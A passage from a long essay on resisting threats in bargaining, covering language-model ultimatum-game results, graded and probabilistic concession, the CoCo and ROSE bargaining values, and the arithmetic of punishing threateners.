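| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Most of these models would be easy to exploit. A proposer that knew it was facing GPT-5 mini could keep almost everything, and one facing Llama 3.3 could keep about 90%. Only Mistral's minimum acceptable offer was close to half.

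A proposer earns less when it doesn't know which model it faces. Suppose each model always accepts its average minimum and the proposer meets one of the six at random. The best offer is then 16.5%, which four of the six accept, leaving the proposer with about 56% on average. If it could identify the model every time, it would average about 80%. The mixture gives some protection that most of the individual models lack, but which disappears once the proposer can recognise its opponent. Araujo and Uhlig found most of the models' answers very consistent for a given prompt, so anyone with access to the same model could find out its minimum by asking.

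Behaviour differs widely between situations, which the averages don't show. Llama 3.3 offered about 92% of a $10 sum when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20% when it advised a human in the same position. When DeepSeek advised a human who faced an AI, its offers were always below its own minimum as a responder. A model's behaviour in one role is therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour in the other.

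Some models would accept a smaller share of a larger sum, as the Indian villagers did. On the fitted trend, DeepSeek's minimum acceptable share falls from about 24% of $10 to about 4% of $10,000, and Gemma's from about 20% to about 3%. GPT-5 mini and Mistral showed no such change, and Llama 3.3's minimum rose slightly.

Several models explained their generous offers as a way to avoid rejection. In one case, Mistral recommended keeping $1 and giving an AI responder $9. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful and polite may be responsible, though they caution that a model's stated reasons don't reliably show how it reached its answer. They also cite earlier studies in which giving models a personality, such as an age and temperament, brought their play closer to that of humans. Someone who deploys a model to negotiate could presumably instruct it to be firmer, but the models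 in these experiments had no such instructions.

### When refusal costs more than the offer

In the ultimatum game, a responder who turns down $2 out of $10 loses $2 and costs the proposer $8, so the responder gives up 25 cents for each dollar the proposer loses. Turning down $4 costs the proposer $6, which raises the ratio to 67 cents per dollar. If Alice has committed to pressing her button, refusing her demand costs Bob an extra $9,000 and leaves her $1,500 worse off than if he had paid, so he loses $6 for each dollar she loses.

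People in all 15 populations rejected offers less often as the offers rose towards half. This could be because higher offers are fairer or because they are more expensive to refuse, and the game can't separate the two. In the Indian experiment, rejections almost vanished when the sums became large, even though refusing a 20% offer always costs the responder 25 cents for each dollar the proposer loses. This suggests that the total amount given up matters, so people facing serious harm would probably refuse less often still. But a threat may make people angrier than a stingy offer does, and Rotemberg attributes much of the rejection in these games to anger at selfishness.

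The players also had only their own money at stake. A family that refuses a kidnapper risks someone else's life, which would make most people far more willing to pay. And because the game was anonymous and played only once, the players had no reputation to protect.

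## Accepting unfair terms only when both sides lose by it

A responder in the ultimatum game can only take the offer or destroy the whole sum. Most real bargains can also end with both sides getting less than they might have but more than nothing. Graded concession, which Yudkowsky proposed in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, uses these outcomes.

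### Twelve each, or ten and eleven

Yudkowsky's example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In each round, both get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The players can read each other's source code, which lets them make binding agreements. Cooperating in every round gives (12, 12), with the target's payoff first. Defecting in every round gives (8, 8), the disagreement point.

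Suppose the other player will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided that the target cooperates in all four. The result is (9, 14). The target would get 1 more than it would without a deal, but if it agrees, every player who can read its code will offer it only these terms. Yudkowsky thinks the target should obviously refuse.

The harder case is a player who sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair and finds (12, 12) as insulting as the target finds (9, 14). If the target accepts (11, 13), anyone can gain 1 by professing the same belief. If both stand firm, they get (8, 8). Yudkowsky suggests settling for something like (10, 11). The other player then gets 11 when it could have had 12 by agreeing to an even split, so nobody has a reason to fake its belief. It can accept the compromise on the same grounds, because by its own standard the target should have received 11 and got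 only 10. (The game can't quite produce (11, 13), since a target who gets 11 on average leaves the other player at most about 12.7, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures.)

### A schedule of worse and worse bargains

To apply the policy generally, the target starts from the outcome it considers fair. Yudkowsky assumed that it has some way of identifying this outcome, which is a separate problem. The target then lists further outcomes it would accept, each worse for both sides than the one before. His example is (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The list should stop before the terms become too lopsided, and after that the target falls back on the disagreement point.

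A commenter turned the list into a function. For each payoff u that the target might receive, f(u) is the most it will let the other side receive, and f(u) falls as u falls. The simplest version is a straight line. If T is the target's own fair share and F is the other side's,

f(u) = F − s(T − u)

where s is the penalty rate, the amount the other side loses for each unit the target loses. In Yudkowsky's list s is 1/2. Any s above zero makes the policy unexploitable if the other side knows the schedule, because the most it can get is F, and it gets F only when the target gets T.

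When both parties have schedules, they can look for the best outcome that both allow. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both use a penalty rate of 1/2, and the target starts from (12, 12) while the other player starts from (11, 13).

| Target gets | Other player insists on at least | Target allows at most | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 13 | 11.5 | No |
| 10.5 | 12 | 11.25 | No |
| 10 | 11 | 11 | Yes |
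| 9.5 | 10 | 10.75 | Yes, but worse for both |

The schedules meet at (10, 11), the compromise Yudkowsky suggested. If the other player had started from (10, 14), the schedules would have met at (8, 10). Each extra point the other player claims at the target's expense lowers its own payoff by 1 and the target's by 2, so it does best by claiming no more than 12. The target would also lose by inflating its own claim.

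At (8, 10) the target does no better than with no deal. With a penalty rate this steep, a two-point disagreement about what each side deserves is enough to leave the target with nothing to gain from an agreement.

### Armstrong's variant

In the post's comments, Stuart Armstrong suggested that each side should receive what the other considers fair for it. The target thinks 12 is fair for the other player, who thinks 11 is fair for the target, so the outcome is (11, 12). Both get 1 more than under Yudkowsky's compromise. Neither player can raise its own payoff by changing its idea of fairness, because that idea only determines what the other player gets.

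Armstrong's variant is the special case in which s is zero. The difference is clear in the earlier example, where two people are dividing $100 and each believes their fair share is $60.

| Penalty rate used by both | Each gets | Left unused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Armstrong) | $40.00 | $20.00 |
| 0.01 | $39.80 | $20.40 |
| 0.1 | $37.78 | $24.44 |
| 0.25 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| 0.5 | $20.00 | $60.00 |

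Even Armstrong's variant leaves $20 unused, because each side refuses to let the other have more than $40. One commenter proposed giving the remainder to a third party. Either side could then try to bribe the third party to hand some of it back, so the commenter suggested paying each side slightly less to cancel any gain from bribery, or involving so many people that bribing them all would be impractical.

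The main objection to the variant is that under Armstrong's rule the other player gets 12 whether it considers 11 or 8.5 fair for the target, so nothing stops it from choosing 8.5. A commenter called players "pirates" if they pick the outcome that is worst for the other side when several are equally good for themselves. Such players usually count as rational in game theory, because it doesn't specify how a rational player breaks ties. A player who is slightly spiteful, or who makes a small mistake, could do the same damage. A player could even threaten to lower its opinion of what the target deserves, without losing anything itself.

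The same commenter proposed keeping Yudkowsky's penalty but making it tiny. With a rate of 0.01 on both sides, the outcome is about (10.99, 11.99), so each player gives up roughly a hundredth of a point. A player who then cut the target's payoff by 5 would lose 0.05. That loss is enough to deter a pirate, who has nothing to gain, but deterring someone willing to pay two cents to cost the target a dollar would require a rate above 0.02.

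I find no flaw in this as long as everyone uses a schedule.

Yudkowsky pointed out that because some people will accept exploitative terms, the penalty must be steep enough to stop others from inflating their claims in the hope of meeting such people. Suppose a player could get 12 from everyone with an honest claim but claims 13 instead. With penalty rates of 0.01, the player gets 13 from those who accept exploitative terms and 11.99 from everyone else, so inflating the claim is profitable if more than about 1% of people accept. With rates of 1/2, the player gets only 11 from everyone else, so more than half would have to accept. Steeper penalties therefore protect better against opportunists but waste more when the disagreement is honest.

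### Students who could shrink the pie

Andreoni, Castillo and Petrie (2005), in *Revealing Preferences for Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, tested what people do when they can reduce a bargain instead of rejecting it. Ninety-six University of Wisconsin students played 20 rounds with changing partners, bargaining over ten quarters each round. The proposer chose how to split each 25-cent coin. In the standard game, the responder could only accept or reject. In the other version, the responder chose how many of the ten coins to divide, and choosing fewer shrank both payoffs in proportion.

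Responders rejected 126 of 480 offers in the standard game. When they could also shrink the sum, they rejected 73 outright and shrank another 129. On average they divided 7.0 of the ten coins, compared with 7.4 in the standard game, so the gentler option led to slightly more waste. Proposers also made more very low offers. Offers of 2 to 7 cents per coin made up 18% of the total, up from 7% in the standard game, and some of them earned the proposer an average of almost twice what they would have earned in the standard game. But the most profitable offer rose from 44% to 48% of the money, so partial punishment still gave proposers a reason to be fair.

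These responders weren't following a schedule announced beforehand, and they varied widely. *What Do Bargainers' Preferences Look Like?* (Andreoni, Castillo and Petrie, 2003) found that about half the participants in an earlier version of the game, which people played only once, cared only about money. If that many targets accept whatever they can get, even a penalty rate of 1/2 barely deters inflated claims.

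Partial punishment fails if the target can't push the other side below its fair share. Rabin (1996), in *Bargaining Structure, Fairness, and Efficiency*, gives the example of a proposer who can split $20 either evenly or $18 to $2. The responder can't reject the offer, but can spend 10 cents on sabotage that costs the proposer $3. A proposer who takes the $18 and is sabotaged still keeps $15, more than the $10 from an even split. An employee who can't afford to quit, and can retaliate only by working less carefully, may be in this position.

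Rabin's argument could also explain the extra waste in the experiment. If the only available punishment is drastic, proposers who expect it avoid provoking it, but they may accept a mild punishment to get more. Rabin adds that mild punishments could still waste less when proposers often misjudge how responders will react, which seems likely between strangers.

### A reduced bargain or a lottery

Probabilistic concession can discourage the same unfair demands, but it usually wastes more. Accepting (11, 13) 80% of the time gives an average of (10.4, 12), while Armstrong's variant gives (11, 12) for certain. To hold the other player to an average of 11, as Yudkowsky's compromise does, the target could accept only 60% of the time and would average 9.8 instead of 10. Accepting 60% of the time also leaves a 40% chance of no deal, which matters a great deal if no deal means the threat is carried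 out.

But a lottery works even when the demand can't be divided, whereas graded concession requires some way to make the terms worse for both sides, and the other side has to be willing to accept them. The advantage of graded concession is that nobody has to trust a random draw, because both sides can check the agreed terms against the schedule. However, they have to trust that the waste is permanent. Two people who have left $20 unclaimed would both gain by going back and sharing it, and if they expect to do so, the penalty for an inflated claim shrinks or disappears. Armstrong acknowledged that his outcome leaves room for further negotiation, and that blackmail could return at that stage.

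Honest disagreement about fairness leads to some loss under either policy. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* argues that the lottery wastes little when people's ideas of fairness are close, but that in complicated real dealings it could be almost as bad as never giving in unless people revise those ideas. Someone who revises their idea of fairness whenever others reject it may become exploitable again. The reply was that children learning to play together might reasonably revise their ideas, but adults facing strangers with very different values probably shouldn't, and certainly not towards anything lopsided. Schedules have the same difficulty, though they at least let both sides' views affect the terms.

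More recent work tries to limit the damage without any agreement on what is fair. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies players who submit computer programs that can read each other. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each prefers a program that is willing to renegotiate a failed bargain, at least to the point where the player gets the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, explains that this leaves nobody worse off than if they had fully conceded to the other side. Two people dividing $100 would be guaranteed only zero, which is no better than walking away, but two states that would otherwise fight over a territory would be spared the war. Lukas Finnveden has since pointed out a gap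 in the argument, because the other side might gain by toughening its terms against a player who is always willing to renegotiate.

The two policies differ most on extortion. Yudkowsky notes that his rule excludes giving in to blackmail, because a successful blackmailer ends up better off than without the threat. Bob could still agree to terms that leave Alice slightly worse off than if she had never threatened him, such as paying her $200 if she burns $250. She would lose $50 instead of the $500 it costs her to press the button, and he would lose $200 instead of $10,000. But if she has committed to pressing it unless she gets the full $1,000, she can't accept, and graded concession becomes strict refusal. Under probabilistic concession, Bob would still pay her almost a third of the time.

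### Paperclips next door

Graded concession, like probabilistic concession, fails if the other side can make up its loss elsewhere. In Yudkowsky's example, a buyer wants paperclips for less than the fair price. The seller agrees to the lower price but sells only half as many, which looks like a loss for the buyer. But if the shop next door makes the same offer, the buyer gets all the paperclips they wanted at the lower price.

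Suppose a buyer wants 100 paperclips and values them at 15 cents each, and they cost 5 cents each to make. At a fair price of 10 cents, the buyer gains $5. If the buyer insists on 8 cents and the seller will sell only 50 at that price, the buyer gains only $3.50. But if the buyer can get another 50 next door on the same terms, the total gain rises to $7, which is $2 more than at the fair price. Limiting the quantity therefore works only if the second trip costs the buyer more than $2.

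An employer faces the same problem when it answers a demand for higher hourly pay by agreeing to the higher rate for only half the hours. The worker earns less from this job, but loses nothing by making the demand if another employer will pay the same rate for the other half.

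## Setting a fair share that threats do not move

Both kinds of partial concession measure unfair offers against a fair share, which the target still has to work out. The standard methods in game theory are a poor choice because they give a larger share to whoever can do more harm. A target who used one of them would accept many threats as fair offers.

### Nash's threats

Nash's original theory of bargaining takes the disagreement point as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends it to cases where the parties can threaten each other. Each party first commits to what it will do if they fail to reach a deal, and these two threats determine the disagreement point. Each then names the payoff it wants. If the demands are compatible, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both carry out their threats.

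When the parties can pay each other, the solution is to choose the outcome with the largest total value and split the gain over the disagreement point evenly. Each party therefore wants a disagreement point that leaves it as far ahead of the other as possible, even if it would do badly there itself.

If Alice threatens to press her button, the disagreement point is a loss of $500 for her and $10,000 for Bob. Avoiding those losses saves them $10,500 together. If they split that saving evenly, Bob pays Alice $4,750, which leaves her that much better off than if they had never met. Her actual demand of $1,000 is well below what this standard would give her. If Bob has his counterthreat button, his payment falls to $4,250, so he too has a reason to acquire a threat.

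In Nash's solution, nobody carries out a threat, because the threats only affect the division. But this works only if each party is bound to carry out its threat when they fail to agree, even though it would regret doing so. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce consider enforcing threats a problem in Nash's one-off setting, but a much smaller one when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts.

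### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, reached the same division through a simpler formula. If an outcome pays the two players x and y, then

x = (x + y)/2 + (x − y)/2

y = (x + y)/2 − (x − y)/2

The first term is the same for both players, so they agree on making it as large as possible. The second is a pure contest in which each tries to get as far ahead of the other as it can. A player's cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, is half the largest total plus half the lead the player can secure in the contest. The players work out how the contest would end and settle the difference with a payment, without playing it out.

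The result looks sensible in many cases. Kalai and Kalai give the example of a player who can give up $1 so that the other gains $101. Together they can gain at most $100, and if the first player does nothing, neither is ahead. Each should therefore end up with $50, so the second player pays the first $51.

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) shows that the major solutions of this type, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten, give the same result when two players can pay each other and know all the payoffs. So a target who dislikes the result for Alice's button can't change it by switching to another of these solutions.

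### A choice that only Bob can make

The next example reverses the roles. Bob alone chooses what happens, and Alice can only pay him or refuse to.

| Bob's option | Alice gets | Bob gets | Total | Bob's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His favourite | 0 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Best for both together | 60 | 20 | 80 | −40 |
| The threat | −100 | 38 | −62 | 138 |

The largest total payoff is 80, so each starts with 40. In the contest Bob would choose the threat, which puts him 138 ahead, and half of that is 69. The CoCo value is therefore 109 for Bob and −29 for Alice. They reach it when Bob takes the option with the largest total and Alice pays him 89. This leaves her worse off than if Bob had ignored her and done what he liked best.

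Without the threat, Bob's CoCo value would be 60.5. The threat raises it by 48.5, to 109, even though he would never want to carry it out. Each extra dollar of harm he threatened to do to Alice would raise it by another 50 cents. If Alice treats 109 as his fair share, she will pay it every time. If she treats 41 as his fair share, a demand for 109 backed by this threat has a threshold q* of 3/71, so she should concede less than about 4% of the time.

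Bob's share is 41 under the ROSE value, which the pseudonymous writer Diffractor proposed in 2022. Alice notes that Bob can get 41 by himself, so she offers to top up his payoff to 41 and a cent if he takes the option that is best for both together. The top-up costs her slightly over 21. Ignoring the cent, Bob ends up with 41 and Alice with 39. His threat does not affect the calculation, because carrying it out was never the best he could do for himself.

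### Which axiom has to go

Kalai and Kalai proved that the CoCo value is the only one that satisfies six axioms. The players' values must add up to the largest possible total payoff. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs must add the same constant to their value. A player must never gain from losing an option or from losing information. A player who comes out ahead in every outcome must not have the lower value. Gaining an option that duplicates a mixture of existing ones must not change either player's value.

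In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor picks the axiom about losing options. In a game of chicken, a driver whose car was built without a steering wheel can only go straight, so a sensible opponent will swerve. If the car had a wheel, the opponent could reasonably ask the driver to swerve some of the time, so the extra option makes the driver worse off.

The same axiom lets Bob profit from his threat. Suppose that, without a deal, Bob's only option were to harm Alice. She might well pay him a lot to avoid this, since he wouldn't be choosing to harm her. The axiom then implies that he must get at least as much when he also has harmless options. Diffractor rejects that step, because someone who chooses to do harm in order to be paid to stop differs from someone who has no other option.

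Diffractor's first replacement kept the even split but changed the disagreement point. If talks fail, each party should do what is best for itself given what the other is doing. Bob would fall back on his favourite option, and an even split of the remaining gain would give him 60.5 with or without the threat. When both parties can act, there may be many such fallbacks, and the rule doesn't determine which to use.

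Another weakness appears if Bob slightly enjoys hurting Alice, so that carrying out the threat is worth 42 to him instead of 38. It is then his favourite option, so it becomes the fallback.

| Threat available, as (Alice, Bob) | Bob's CoCo value | Bob's share, splitting evenly from his favourite option | Bob's ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 60.5 | 41 |
| (−100, 38) | 109 | 60.5 | 41 |
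| (−200, 38) | 159 | 60.5 | 41 |
| (−100, 42) | 111 | 111 | 42 |

A small change in Bob's tastes moves his share by more than 50 under the even split, but by one under the ROSE value. A commenter made the related objection that the even split gives people a reason to change their preferences before they bargain, since Bob would gain by becoming a little crueler.

The same commenter also defended the CoCo value, arguing that a party that can choose its whole policy in advance should plan to do its worst if talks fail, provided that plan gets it a better deal. But the plan works only if the other side concedes more because of it, and the two approaches disagree about whether the other side should.

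### Why the answer has to be 39 and 41

When only Bob can act, Diffractor proved that the ROSE value is the only solution that satisfies five axioms:

- **Maximin dominance:** each party gets at least what it can guarantee itself whatever the other does.
- **Pareto optimality:** the payoffs add up to the largest possible total.
- **Redundancy invariance:** adding an option that Bob could already produce changes nothing.
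- **Action monotonicity for Bob:** gaining an option never leaves him worse off.
- **Threat resistance:** nothing changes if a party gets buttons that destroy payoffs, cost nothing to press and can accompany any other move.

The proof builds up to Bob's situation from a simpler game in which he has only two options. One gives Alice 60 and Bob 20, and the other, which is made up, gives Alice 39 and Bob 41. Bob can guarantee himself 41. Alice can guarantee herself 39 by refusing to pay, since neither option gives her less. The largest total is 80, so the only possible solution is 39 for her and 41 for him.

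Next, Bob gains the power to destroy any amount of either party's payoff. By threat resistance, the solution stays the same. Adding his favourite option, (0, 41), and his threat, (−100, 38), doesn't change it either, because both are redundant. He could already produce the first by choosing (39, 41) and destroying 39 of Alice's payoff, and the second by destroying 139 of hers and 3 of his own.

The final step removes the destructive power and the made-up option, which leaves the original game. Losing options can't raise Bob's share above 41, and he can still get 41 from his favourite option, so his share stays at 41. Alice gets the other 39 of the 80.

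The proof applies the axiom about losing options to Bob, although Diffractor rejects the axiom in general. This is harmless here because Alice has no moves of her own, so Bob never gains from losing options.

### When both sides can act

With two active parties, Diffractor imagines a coin toss to decide who has the initiative. The winner commits to a strategy, assuming that the other will respond in whatever way is best for itself. It then pays the other just enough to choose the response with the largest total payoff instead. The other party can in turn guarantee the winner what it could have extracted, in exchange for switching to the best outcome overall, and keep the rest. A party's ROSE value is its average over the two results of the toss.

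In symbols, let M be the largest total the parties can reach. For each strategy Alice might commit to, take the largest total still possible and subtract the most that Bob could get for himself. Let S_A be the highest value she can give this difference, and let S_B be the same for Bob. Then

Alice gets M/2 + (S_A − S_B)/2

Bob gets M/2 + (S_B − S_A)/2

This has the same form as the CoCo value, except that the parties compete over how much each could extract by paying the other, rather than how far ahead each could get. Suppose Alice gains a button that destroys 30 of Bob's payoff whatever he does. If she presses it, the total and the most that Bob can get for himself both fall by 30. The difference between them is unchanged, so the button is worth nothing to her.

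In a game of chicken with payoffs in dollars, the driver with the initiative goes straight and gets 1, and the other swerves and gets −1. A fair coin toss decides who has the initiative, so both drivers have a ROSE value of 0. A driver whose car has no steering wheel has a ROSE value of 1, while under the CoCo value that driver would have to pay the other a dollar to swerve and would end up with 0. The drawback of the ROSE value is that it gives drivers a reason to throw the wheel away if they can do so before the calculation starts.

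Diffractor considered this two-party version less secure than the version in which only Bob acts. A similar proof exists, but its axioms are harder to justify.

Extending the method beyond two parties caused further problems. Diffractor first treated coalitions as single players and divided each coalition's gains among its members according to what each added. In one test case, housemates face a bomb that will destroy the house unless someone puts a dollar in it. When the bomb was treated as a player, it received almost a dollar less than it could get by exploding. The fix puts all the players in a random order and lets each extract what it can from those after it, which gives the method its full name, random-order surplus extraction.

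### What graded concession contributes

Another way to reach the ROSE value is to split the gain evenly from a disagreement point, which graded concession supplies. Each party takes as fair the result it would get if it had the initiative, and refuses to let the other have more than that result would leave them. In chicken, this means each driver holds the other to −1. They could average −1 each by both swerving nine times in ten and crashing the tenth. Both would rather not crash, so they move to the outcome with the best total and split the gain, which brings each to 0.

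This is close to Armstrong's variant of graded concession, in which each side gets what the other considers fair for it, except that the leftover money is then shared. Sharing it would normally reward inflated claims. If two people are dividing $100 and one claims $80 while the other claims $60, they first get $40 and $20, and splitting the remaining $40 equally gives them $60 and $40. The ROSE value avoids this by calculating each side's claim from the moves available in the game, so nobody can raise their share just by saying that a larger one is fair.

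But both sides have to use the same calculation, and a threatener who uses the CoCo value will find Alice's offer of 41 insulting. Alice can still treat 41 as Bob's fair share when she draws up a schedule of reduced bargains.

### How bad the alternative is

When the parties can do nothing without agreeing on an outcome, the ROSE approach gives much less weight to the disagreement point than Nash's does. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100, neither can pay more than that, and failing to agree would cost Alice $50 and Bob nothing. Nash's solution for a given disagreement point gives Bob $75, because Alice would lose more if they failed to agree. The ROSE approach gives each of them $50, and would still do so if failure cost Alice $5,000.

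The disagreement point matters only if it lets someone walk away from a bad deal. If Alice would get $20 without an agreement, Bob can't reasonably ask for more than $80, while she can still ask for the full $100. The ROSE result is then $60 for her and $40 for him. Limiting the disagreement point's influence in this way helps the target of a threat, since a threatener often can't improve its own position but can make refusal worse for the target.

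### Threats that still pay

The threat-resistance axiom covers only harm that the target suffers whatever it does. A conditional threat harms the target only if it chooses certain options, and Diffractor concedes that such threats still benefit the threatener.

Suppose Alice discovers a way to reduce to zero what Bob gets from his favourite option and from his threat, without affecting the option that pays (60, 20). If she has the initiative, he can now get at most 20, so she can extract 60 instead of 39. If he has the initiative, he can still extract 41. Her ROSE value rises from 39 to 49.5, and his falls from 41 to 30.5.

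Making the sabotage more harmful doesn't help her. If it made Bob lose 1,000 instead of reducing his payoff to zero, he would still have the option that gives him 20, and her value would still be 49.5. Under the ROSE value, a conditional threat benefits the threatener in proportion to what she can gain from it, whereas the CoCo value can also reward the severity of the harm. If both parties became very good at spoiling each other's options, the result would approach a coin toss over who gets their way.

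It isn't obvious that a good solution should resist all such threats. One commenter imagined owning gold that a neighbour could steal. The owner can defend the house, which makes stealing much worse for the neighbour without affecting the neighbour's other options. This is formally a conditional threat, but few people would want a rule that lets the neighbour ignore it. A rule would need some idea of what belongs to whom to distinguish the homeowner from a saboteur, and the payoffs alone don't include that information.

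### The baker's profit

Threat resistance disadvantages people who have something useful to offer. In another commenter's example, Bob, a baker, has already made some bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. He gets nothing from throwing it away, so under the ROSE value Alice pays him one cent. The commenter asked how an honest baker could make a profit.

The commenter's own answer was for Bob and Alice to agree on payment before he bakes. Bob phones Alice and tells her the ingredients cost $1. If she is certain to want the bread, she commits to paying $1.01. If there is a 50% chance she'll want it, she can commit to paying either $1.01 regardless or $2.02 only if she takes the bread. Bob then covers his costs, provided she commits before she knows whether she wants it.

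But he still makes only a cent. Counting his labour as a cost would raise the price to a living wage, and another customer willing to pay $3 would raise it to $3, because selling to that customer would become his favourite option. Neither change gives him a share of what the bread is worth to Alice. The same thing happens to the player in Kalai and Kalai's example who can sacrifice $1 to bring someone $101. That player receives $51 under the CoCo value and barely more than $1 under the ROSE value.

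The two results have a common cause. The CoCo value rewards Bob both for withholding a favour and for threatening harm, while the ROSE value rewards him for neither when only he can act. Armstrong's distinction between trade and extortion would separate the two cases by what happens by default, but the ROSE value doesn't use a default. The problem disappears when both parties have to agree on a price before anything happens. The ROSE approach then splits the gain evenly, so the car worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the buyer sells for $6,500. Whether the baker makes a living therefore depends on whether he can bargain over the price beforehand or can only decide what to do with the loaf.

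### More than one fair outcome

When the parties cannot pay each other money, the calculation needs an exchange rate between their payoffs. Diffractor measures this rate at the outcome under consideration. It is the amount one party would have to lose there for the other to gain a little. An outcome is a ROSE point if the calculation, using that outcome's rate, gives the same outcome. Some games have several ROSE points, and Alice and Bob may each insist on a different one.

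Diffractor suggested bargaining over the ROSE points in the same way, with each round narrowing the range. Every ROSE point is at least as good for both parties as tossing a coin to decide who gets their favourite outcome, so even the worst result for Alice should improve with each round. A commenter objected that the range never shrinks to a single point, and that one obstinate player could threaten to wreck everything over what remains. Diffractor had not proved that the procedure works.

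Diffractor also reported finding a different solution that provably withstands conditional threats but still needed a lot of work, and then published on other subjects. Later research in game theory has mostly developed the approach that counts threats. In *Cooperative Strategic Games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) count a player's ability to threaten others as part of what their position is worth, and give axioms for games with any number of players. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) applies a similar decomposition to bargaining problems and arrives at Nash's solution.

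In *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023, revised May 2026), Chen, Richley and colleagues extended the approach to games with many stages. They measure each coalition by the largest lead it can guarantee when everyone else works together to stop it, and use the results to set payments that make cooperation worthwhile for software agents. One of their two methods is the only one that satisfies a set of axioms that includes a requirement about balanced threats. Agents paid this way would have the same reason as Bob to look for more harmful options.

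## Punishing those who make threats

Refusing a demand denies the threatener its gain, and retaliation also harms the threatener. That added harm lets the target concede more often without making threats profitable. How much more often depends on whether the target punishes every threat or only those the threatener carries out.

### Two thresholds

Let r be what the punishment costs the threatener. If the target punishes every threat, the threatener loses r whether or not the target concedes. Threatening is then unprofitable when

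qg − (1 − q)c − r < n

which gives

q < (n + c + r) / (g + c)

If the target punishes only executed threats, the threatener loses r only after a refusal. Threatening is then unprofitable when

qg − (1 − q)(c + r) < n

which gives

q < (n + c + r) / (g + c + r)

Without punishment, Alice's threshold q* is one third. Suppose Bob can impose a punishment that costs her $400. If he punishes every threat, q* rises to 900/1,500, or 60%. If he punishes her only after she presses her button, q* is 900/1,900, or about 47%.

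| Cost of the punishment to Alice | q* if Bob punishes every threat | q* if Bob punishes only executed threats |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 33% | 33% |
| $400 | 60% | 47% |
| $1,000 | 100% | 60% |
| $2,000 | Over 100% | 71% |
| $10,000 | Over 100% | 91% |

Once r exceeds g − n ($1,000 here), punishing every threat makes threats unprofitable even if Bob always pays. Punishing only executed threats can never achieve this, however harsh the punishment, because if Bob always pays, Alice never has to carry out her threat and so is never punished.

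Punishing every threat also deters bluffers, who would otherwise lose nothing when a target refuses. If every threat costs the threatener $400, bluffing for $1,000 loses money on average when Bob pays less than 40% of the time.

These figures apply only if the punishment is certain. If Alice escapes it four times out of five, a $2,000 punishment deters her only as much as a guaranteed $400 one. If criminals demand a ransom of €2 million and have a one in a hundred chance of being arrested, the punishment would have to be as bad for them as losing €200 million for victims to be able to always pay without encouraging further attacks.

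### Paying first and punishing afterwards

Bob has a counterthreat button that costs him $1,000 to press and costs Alice $2,000. Suppose he pays the $1,000 she demands and then presses it. Alice ends up $1,000 worse off than if she had left him alone, so if she knows his policy, she has no reason to threaten him. If she threatens him anyway, he loses $2,000, while a strict refuser would lose $10,000.

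But Alice can extend her demand and say that she will press her button unless Bob pays and leaves his own button alone. If he pays and then punishes her, he has refused part of the demand, and she carries out the threat.

The policy therefore works only if the threatener can no longer do the harm when the punishment arrives, or if the threatener can't stop someone else from carrying out the punishment. Police can pursue a kidnapper once the hostage is safe, but a hacker who has copied a victim's files can keep them indefinitely and publish them at any time.

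### Why anyone would carry out the punishment

Once Alice has pressed her button, Bob would lose another $1,000 by pressing his and wouldn't recover any of his money. If he considers only this encounter, he won't press it, and Alice can predict that. A vow to punish looks much like a threat itself, and is hard to believe for the same reason.

Retaliation can also interrupt an ongoing attack, satisfy a desire for revenge, or, if others learn of it, build a reputation that prevents later attacks. Retaliating is worth the $1,000 if it lowers Bob's chance of losing another $10,000 by more than ten percentage points. The modelling study *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* suggests that costly punishment may have evolved partly for its reputational value, in settings where others can find out about recent punishments at some cost.

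### Kavka's paradoxes

The problem is harder when the punishment would be morally wrong as well as harmful to the punisher. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to strike back. If it bluffed, its enemy would probably find out through leaks or spies. But if an attack came anyway, striking back would kill millions of civilians and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to do it.

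Kavka considers cases where the intention to retaliate is probably necessary to prevent a very harmful injustice and very likely to succeed. The threatened harm must also be roughly no greater than the harm the intention would prevent. He assumes that when so much is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences, provided they are unlikely to do something inherently evil as a result. This assumption leads to three paradoxes.

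First, it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Many philosophers had assumed that intending a wrong is itself wrong. Kavka answers that a deterrent intention matters mainly because of its effect on other people. If it deters them, there is never an occasion to act on it.

Second, a vengeful person can sincerely intend to retaliate, but a rational and morally good person can't, because they know they would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate when the time came.

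Third, it may therefore be right for good people to try to corrupt themselves, for example through a re-education programme that teaches them to value revenge over innocent lives. A leader who is already vengeful might have a duty not to reform. The alternatives to self-corruption are to hand control to someone eager to punish or to a machine that retaliates automatically.

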